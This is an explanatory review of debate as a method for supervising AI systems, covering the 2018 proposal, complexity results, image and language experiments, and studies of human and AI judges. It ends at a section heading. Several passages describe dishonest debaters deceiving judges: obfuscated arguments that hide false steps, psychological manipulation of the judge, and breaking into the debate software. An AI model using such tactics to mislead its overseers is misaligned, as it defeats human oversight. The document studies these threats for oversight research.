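# The open questions in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) and what later research found

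## The debate game and the questions its authors left open

Debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Two AI agents argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so the agents learn to make whatever kind of argument wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They hoped that honest arguments would win, but said that only experiments could settle whether they do.

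### Supervising what people cannot check

The debate proposal addresses a shortage of reliable training signals. For an easy task, such as labelling photographs, a person can show the system what to do and the system learns to imitate. Other tasks are too hard for people to perform, but people can still judge the results. Few people could work the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. On still harder tasks, people cannot judge even what they see, because the behaviour is too intricate or the flaw too subtle. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. If human approval is the only reward on such a task, the system learns to produce what looks right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Irving and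 colleagues, raises the same worry that human feedback may no longer be enough to steer AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

One remedy is to have a second AI point out the flaws. But its criticism may be wrong in a way that people cannot see, and then that criticism needs to be criticised too. Debate continues this process, with two agents answering each other until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

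The argument for debate borrows from game theory and the theory of computation. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play means training a model by having it compete against copies of itself, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program AlphaZero. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes far longer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues liken tasks that people can demonstrate to P and tasks that they can only check to NP.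 In an idealised form, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE.

### How the game works

The simplest version has two agents, whom the paper names Alice and Bob, and five steps.

1. Both agents see a question, for example where the user should go on vacation.
2. Each agent states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.
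4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge in this example would do badly to stop early. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads after the opening answers. Alice takes the lead by raising the passport problem, and Bob regains it by pointing to the expedited service. The exchange should therefore run until one agent sees no statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels they have heard enough before then.

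The debate leaves out much that bears on the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. A complete deliberation would be a tree in which every argument branches into all the possible replies to it, and no person could read it all. A debate follows only one path through that tree, but this can be enough because the opponent helps choose the path. If Alice lacks a good reply to even one objection, a capable Bob will raise that one, so if her argument survives, that is evidence that she could have answered his other possible objections too. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. The inference depends on the players' skill, because if Bob overlooks a fatal objection, the survival of Alice's argument is not evidence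 that no such objection exists.

Debate can also shorten arguments that seem to need many sequential steps. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the disputed half. Ten rounds reduce a thousand-step calculation to a single step.

Some of the rules would seem odd to a human debater. An agent that changes its argument midway loses. For example, if Alice answered Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. An agent also loses if one of its arguments is refuted, even if its others stand, because otherwise the debate could not follow a single path. The agents choose their own sides, and both may defend the same answer. An agent may also say that the question is too hard to settle, but it must defend that position against its opponent, because otherwise pleading ignorance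 would be a safe reply to anything.

The basic game extends to questions about a huge document or image. The agents can show the judge small parts of it, provided that neither agent can fake what it shows. Debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody uncovers the coin. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the user can skip the debate, because they need only the answer that an agent gives at step two.

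### The central claim

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that for agents playing under these rules "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

If the claim is true, they hope for three further things:

- At every Nash equilibrium, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for details or counterarguments that the other missed.
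- Self-play, or some similar training method, can come close to such an equilibrium and remain stable there.
- The agents at equilibrium are about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures at all.

None of these follows automatically. For example, even if every lie has a short refutation, training might never teach an agent to find it. The hope about capability also matters commercially, because if debate produced honest but noticeably weaker systems, developers would be tempted to train them some other way.

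### Tests on images

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, and few AI systems knew more than their judges about anything. Irving and colleagues therefore gave their debaters an advantage in information rather than in reasoning. The debaters saw a small image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, while the judge saw only a few of its pixels.

The experimenters trained a small neural network to name the digit from 4 or 6 randomly chosen non-black pixels, then held it fixed as the judge. It was right 48.2% of the time with 4 random pixels and 59.4% with 6. In the debate, an honest player argued for the correct digit and a liar for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. The experimenters assigned these roles because if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become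 honest.

Both players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. Before each move, the search sampled 10,000 possible continuations of the game. It could query the judge freely, so it could check the judge's response to any set of pixels. This approximates very skilled debaters who understand their judge perfectly.

In the main version, the liar had to precommit by naming the false digit before either player revealed a pixel. The player whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the honest player had to win all nine. In the other version, the liar did not precommit and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

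| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, with precommitment | Honest player wins, without precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Precommitment made a large difference, and Irving and colleagues connect this with their reason for expecting short debates to work. It leaves the honest player only one false claim to refute, because the liar can no longer switch to whichever digit the pixels revealed so far suggest. The table's figures average over who went first, which also mattered. With 4 pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0% when moving first.

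The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let players reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not refute an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment is a narrow test of the central claim. The liar could select pixels misleadingly but could not fabricate one, whereas a dishonest debater using words can make things up. The judge also had no fluent or flattering speech to resist, since the debate involved no language. And because no debater learned anything, the results don't show whether self-play would find honest strategies.

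The comparison with random pixels is also weak, because pixels chosen to prove a point should give the judge more information than random ones, with or without an opponent. A stricter baseline is consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed. The 2018 experiment did not include this baseline.

There has been little work on harder images. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) have two agents argue for rival classes of an image, but they do this to explain the decisions of an existing classifier, not to supervise one. The closest successor is Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which did include consultancy. They gave four vision-language models, which accept both images and text, questions about pictures from three benchmarks ranging from simple perception to college-level problems. Whenever two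 models disagreed, each defended its own answer for two rounds before a judge that could read text but could not see the image.

Debate did best throughout, but its margin varied widely. On the questions where the weakest model, Molmo-O, disagreed with another, its own answers were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 46.5% for consultancy and 59.3% for debate. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so adding an opponent improved on consultancy by only 0.6 percentage points. Part of the gain for Molmo-O may come from letting the judge hear a better model.

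The win rates are better evidence for debate. A model's success in debates rose roughly in line with its accuracy, while in consultancy every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata also trained two models on the reasoning the judge gave for its verdicts. Average accuracy on benchmarks left out of that training rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for one and from 63.2% to 67.5% for the other.

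The debaters in this experiment used language, but none was determined to deceive the judge. They defended answers they had given themselves, and nobody had trained them to win. The judge had 32 billion parameters to the debaters' 7 billion, and was weaker only because it could not see the images. It also had no equivalent of the pixels shown to the MNIST judge, because everything it knew about an image came from the debaters' descriptions. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by describing things that are not in the image.

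Irving and colleagues had already built a prototype website for a game that combines unrestricted claims with a small amount of verifiable evidence. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, who cannot see it, judges between them. The debaters may say anything and may draw rectangles to point to parts of the photograph. Each may also reveal one pixel during the game, and that pixel is always genuine.

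Suppose that the photograph shows a cat and Bob has to argue for a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede a green eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. With each lie, Bob has to invent more of the scene, until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel and Alice reveals it. One revealed pixel can be strong evidence because a false statement about any pixel gives the opponent a chance to expose it and win, so a debater who lets a statement about a pixel pass has in effect admitted that it is true.

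People at OpenAI played the game informally, and the honest side tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, which was fairer to the liar because a detailed lie takes effort to construct. These results are encouraging but anecdotal, since the developers published no tally of games, and little was at stake in whether an animal was a cat. Irving and colleagues note that a reader could accept debate for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

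### The open questions

Most of the 2018 paper is analysis of what might go wrong and what to try next. Its worries come to ten questions.

- Will judges believe whatever they already wanted to believe?
- Can judges follow debates that are very long or full of concepts they do not know?
- Does honesty win when the truth depends on weighing many pieces of evidence or on reasoning the judge cannot assess?
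- Does training for debate make agents weaker than training them directly to answer?
- Are agents honest when their play is good but short of optimal?
- Is training stable, or will honest agents forget how to expose lies and so let lying return?
- Does the judge's opinion settle by the end of a debate, or does each new statement reverse it?
- Could an agent manipulate the judge psychologically, or break into the software that runs the debate?
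- Is there a natural form of debate for random processes, where a liar can pick unlikely outcomes one plausible step at a time?
- Does training agents to be convincing amount to training them to deceive?

Four variations on the rules raise questions of their own.

- Can simultaneous statements, paired debates with the order reversed, or a points handicap cancel any advantage from turn order?
- Would lies be easier to discover if each agent could read the other's internal activations?
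- Would a fresh pair of agents at every step remove the motive to defend an earlier agent's lie?
- Would graded scores, in place of a simple win or loss, discourage a losing agent from gambling on a misleading argument?

The paper closes with five requests for research.

- Theoretical models in which judges make mistakes and agents have limited computing power.
- Experiments with human judges on moral questions where the judges are biased.
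- Machine-learning experiments that imitate features of human judges without the complications of language.
- Debates in natural language with real people, as soon as the technology allows.
- Studies of how debate interacts with other safety methods, including those that keep a system safe during training or in unfamiliar conditions.

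## What debate can settle in principle

The 2018 paper's one theorem concerns an idealised debate with a faultless judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. Much of the later theory is about how much of the result still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### How each round adds power

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time. If H answers a question q alone, it can settle the questions in P. If Alice may give H a supporting argument x, it can settle the questions in NP, because the answer is yes exactly when there exists an x that H accepts. If Bob may then reply with a counterargument y, Alice wins only if there exists an x such that, for every y, H still accepts her answer. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

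Each further statement adds another quantifier. With a fixed number of rounds, the game reaches a fixed number of levels above NP. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, meaning that every problem in that class has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE question as an alternating formula of this kind.

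Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 7, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
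|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the game to Bob. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below 2^1000 needs 1,000 halvings. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps.

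The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that Bob always knows which half is false. In the example, he could not know this for 2^1000 without enormous computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE, but it gives them hope that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's weakness, will limit what debate can settle.

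Under the same assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect. In its method, Alice writes out the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, as a circuit of simple logic gates, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 queries, or 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

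Logarithmically many queries therefore suffice for every problem in PSPACE, and any question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input needs at least about log₂ n queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 queries for a million-bit input, which is about right if the judge's circuit is not much larger than the input. The result limits how much the judge reads but not how much work the debaters must do.

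### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand an earlier proposal called amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, because they correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate matches the definition by adversarial games of polynomial length. Amplification matches the definition by recursion of polynomial depth, which splits a problem into smaller problems and then splits those in turn.

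Debate and amplification differ in who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, a model learns to ask what people would ask, while in debate an opponent looks for the weakest point. This matters when there are many possibilities to check. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate about the best one needs only two statements: Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, with ten rounds for 1,024 destinations. The difference disappears if developers also train amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies.

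Both proposals rely on factored cognition, the idea that people can break hard questions into pieces small enough to judge. Abram Demski's essay "Debate Minus Factored Cognition" (2020) explores basing debate instead on the assumption that every bad argument has a counterargument that people would recognise as defeating it. This does not require breaking the question down completely, but the opponent also has to find the counterargument.

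### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with human debaters showed that an opponent can fail to find a flaw even when they know it exists. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates on physics problems. Dishonest debaters first won by familiar tricks, so the researchers changed the rules. To prevent evasion, they made debaters state explicit claims and focused each new round on one of them. To prevent debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of an AI debater that does not know which claim the debate has moved on to.

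One tactic, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, survived these changes. The liar gives a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows where they are. In the prime-counting game, suppose Bob knows by some shortcut that the total cannot be 7, but he cannot count the primes in either half. If Alice has hidden a single false number and Bob picks halves at random, he reaches it in only one debate out of 16, which saves nothing over checking all 16 numbers.

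Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The liar says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. The liar can also say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere that the liar cannot locate. The judge then faces two long arguments and the same vague objection to each.

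Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments each reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They give no figures for how often these arguments fooled judges, so the tests are better evidence that the tactic is widely available than that it usually wins.

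If this is right, debate between limited debaters can't settle most of the questions covered by the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people could then trust debate only on questions in MA, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that a polynomial-time checker can verify using random numbers. They suspect that amplification has the same weakness. They allow one exception, which became important later. If an argument is robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong, random checks will expose a lie.

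### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a person supervising a model that drafts a long legal contract might need to read only a few sentences of it.

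This requires Bob to predict accurately what a person would say about every step, since he does most of the checking himself. It also requires the full argument to be short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be infeasibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then need recursion again, which would bring back obfuscation.

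The same protocol makes progress on random processes, one of the open questions from 2018. The halving method works for a simulation only if each step fully determines the next, because a dishonest debater could otherwise choose the random outcomes that helped its case. Writing all the random numbers into the question would make the theorem hold, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical agents could learn to play that game.

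In the 2023 protocol, Alice states a probability for each uncertain outcome, and the debaters draw the outcome together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge tests it. For example, Alice might exclude a study from a review of caffeine and learning, predicting that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

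This only partly closes the gap. The method requires that small errors in the probabilities not build up into a large error in the answer. If errors can grow by a factor of K, the number of human judgments rises with K². The debaters also have to go through every step, which rules out the exponentially long simulations that halving can handle when no chance is involved. The later recursive protocols model human judgment as a fixed yes or no, so they do not extend the method to random processes.

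### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring recursion back but give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. The test is whether Bob's new estimates fit the one he gave before, except in the last round, when it is a human's answer.

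Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, in a final round she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob is no longer at a disadvantage for not knowing which subclaim is false.

The general proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does if she splits each claim into a few subclaims, but the bound on the computing power he needs contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only when q is small.

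Bob's easier job also makes it easier for him to attack sound arguments. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, he can claim that exactly one is wrong, giving each a 90% chance of being true but the conclusion no chance. Alice could then catch him in only a small error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current version's authors found and corrected it.

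A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable. An honest Alice also loses if all her arguments are unstable, so the stability condition makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over a set of questions, not for each one, and because Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Anyone who trains models this way has to update Bob whenever Alice's strategy changes.

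### Random checks and sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of arguments. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there, until a human judges a claim at the lowest level.

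Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of those 66 at random catches her with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to make that false, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob wins by showing that a single error would overturn her conclusion, so he doesn't need to look for the misreported paper.

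These arguments have sensitivities of about 4 and exactly 50, respectively. Sensitivity is the inverse of the chance that one check will catch a lie. For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to calculate the sensitivity and the best odds for his random choice. Sensitivity in this sense is formally called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

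Debate avoids more checking as the argument gets deeper. With 99 subclaims at every step and three levels, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity at each step is 4, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability.

For every question in this game, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims and find an argument of low sensitivity. Bob has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to be good at spotting lies. He is like an auditor drawing random samples, whereas in the prime-counting game he had to know which half was false.

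Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which the debaters and judge can query but not look inside. If an argument has d levels with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each, reliably detecting a false answer takes on the order of ρ^d queries to human judgment, even if an honest Bob helps the judge. With fewer queries, some set of human answers would always reverse the conclusion, and Bob and the judge would probably miss it. This count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so it is consistent with the logarithmic result, which covers only what the judge reads.

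This limit makes precise the exception that Barnes and Christiano allowed for, and it excludes many arguments. For example, a mathematical proof that needs all 99 of its steps to be right has a sensitivity of 99, so random checks save no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for computer-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

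For robust arguments, a second debater may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how a single AI can convince a weak checker that it has carried out a calculation correctly, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. They consider it unrealistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. Their method requires a calculation fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument during the debate. Neither method protects against a judge who is systematically wrong about the small questions at the end.

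### Questions that debate leaves unsettled

Irving and colleagues require an agent that claims ignorance to defend the claim, and they use a board game to show how it can. Suppose a debate can last 100 moves and the question is who would win the game. Alice says 100 moves are too few to tell. The agents then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough to answer the question. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance.

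A smaller example allows only two moves and asks whether a game's value is at most 4. In one version, the player who wants a low score can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so a claim of ignorance fails. In the other, the value depends on a line of play three moves deep, which that player can avoid only by accepting a 10. The opponent can therefore prove that two moves do not settle the question.

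It is hard to decide how readily a judge should accept an agent's claim of ignorance. People will notice if agents claim ignorance so often that debate becomes useless, but they may not notice when an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent was unable to win by saying so.

The later protocols, prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues, give Alice no such option. She must commit to an answer, and she loses if she can support it only with an argument that is too sensitive, so her defeat does not mean that the opposite answer is true. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the reason for her defeat can help developers interpret it, because a successful objection to sensitivity leaves the original question open. In prover-estimator debate, developers can check Alice's average score, which falls below a known threshold if training has not produced reliable answers.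 But that average covers a whole set of questions and does not identify the ones she could not settle.

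## Whether judges can tell who is right

The theorems about debate assume that the judge correctly answers the small question a debate ends on. Irving and colleagues were not sure this would hold, and several of the worries they raised in 2018 were about human judges.

### Doubts about human judges

People tend to accept or reject an argument based on what they already believe, regardless of its logic, which is called belief bias. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

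The judge may also be unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, names the first lemma she thinks is wrong, and the debate narrows until a single inference is in dispute. A judge who does not know what the terms mean may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Alice cannot then attack the premises, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy with this account, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, or the judge might understand any three consecutive statements but lose track of a hundred.

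An agent might also manipulate the judge outright. Keeping statements short should help, because manipulation would then take several statements and the opponent could win by exposing it. The danger is less remote than it was in 2018. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

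Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies. Developers could train judges, instruct them to think about what is known rather than what they believe, take a majority vote among them, or give better judges more weight. They could also identify the questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

An early trial exposed a simpler problem, which Irving described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Two people who knew quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The judge had some scientific background but did not know the field, and misunderstood how Irving, arguing for the truth, had framed the question. Nobody corrected the misunderstanding, so Irving's case looked harder to make than it was. He concluded that judges may need to speak during a debate, although what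 they say can also reveal their weaknesses to a dishonest debater.

### Debate against consultancy

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed and the judge may question it. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. This imitates training on human feedback, where a person rates a single persuasive response. In open consultancy, the AI defends its own answer. This baseline is harder to beat because a judge can do well just by agreeing with a capable consultant.

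The first natural-language tests used hard reading-comprehension questions. Parrish and colleagues found in two papers from 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and hid the source text from the judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same with AI debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the verdicts more accurate, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges.

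In those experiments the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from passing evidence to the judge, not from exposing bad reasoning.

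### Judges who start with a belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief when nobody has a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of rival statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words.

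The experimenters first asked each judge what they believed about the general topic, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges were wrong. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between two statements before the debate and again after it. The experiments produced 507 judgments, one per person.

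| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Several people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Several people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
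| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result. By that standard, debate corrected people's beliefs, but the evidence is modest. The percentages imply that the single-judge debate condition had only about 92 judges. Their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. The consultancy group started ten percentage points higher, so the two groups ended only about nine points apart.

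Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because judges who had read a debate on one question then answered a related one correctly 58.4% of the time. The statistics do not support this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing, and the 50.6% "before" figure comes from a different question.

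The votes were the most accurate, but they were calculated from judgments people had already made alone, not tested in a separate trial. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the groups talked the debate over and 62.2% after. Judges' confidence was more useful. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Developers could therefore discard unsure verdicts, which is one way to act on the 2018 paper's advice about knowing which questions to avoid. However, a confidence threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the judgments.

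Debate helped AI judges inconsistently. The stronger ones already knew most of the answers, so debate helped them little. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. That drop resembles belief bias, but the model may have been following its instructions, which told it both to keep to its assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

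These results cast some doubt on the 2018 plan to let a model judge most of the debates. They do not rule out the plan, because these models were not trained to predict human verdicts. The questions also required knowledge more than long reasoning, and no domain experts checked the statements.

### When a critic improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied reasoning, using only AI judges. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and the baseline was open consultancy.

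The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score in three of five debater-judge pairings. The gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and 14.0 for Qwen3.5-122B judged by a smaller Qwen model, though this last gain was 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the flawed reasoning behind it.

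Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the model mostly summarised what the critic had said. In each of the five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

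One critique gave most of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals from the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Shorter debates would make labels less expensive to produce, but this result does not show that longer debates are pointless. The proposer defended its own solution and the critic was free to agree, so neither was told to argue for something false. The judge could also often check a solution using a single objection, which may not be possible with a long research plan.

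### Errors that debaters can aim for

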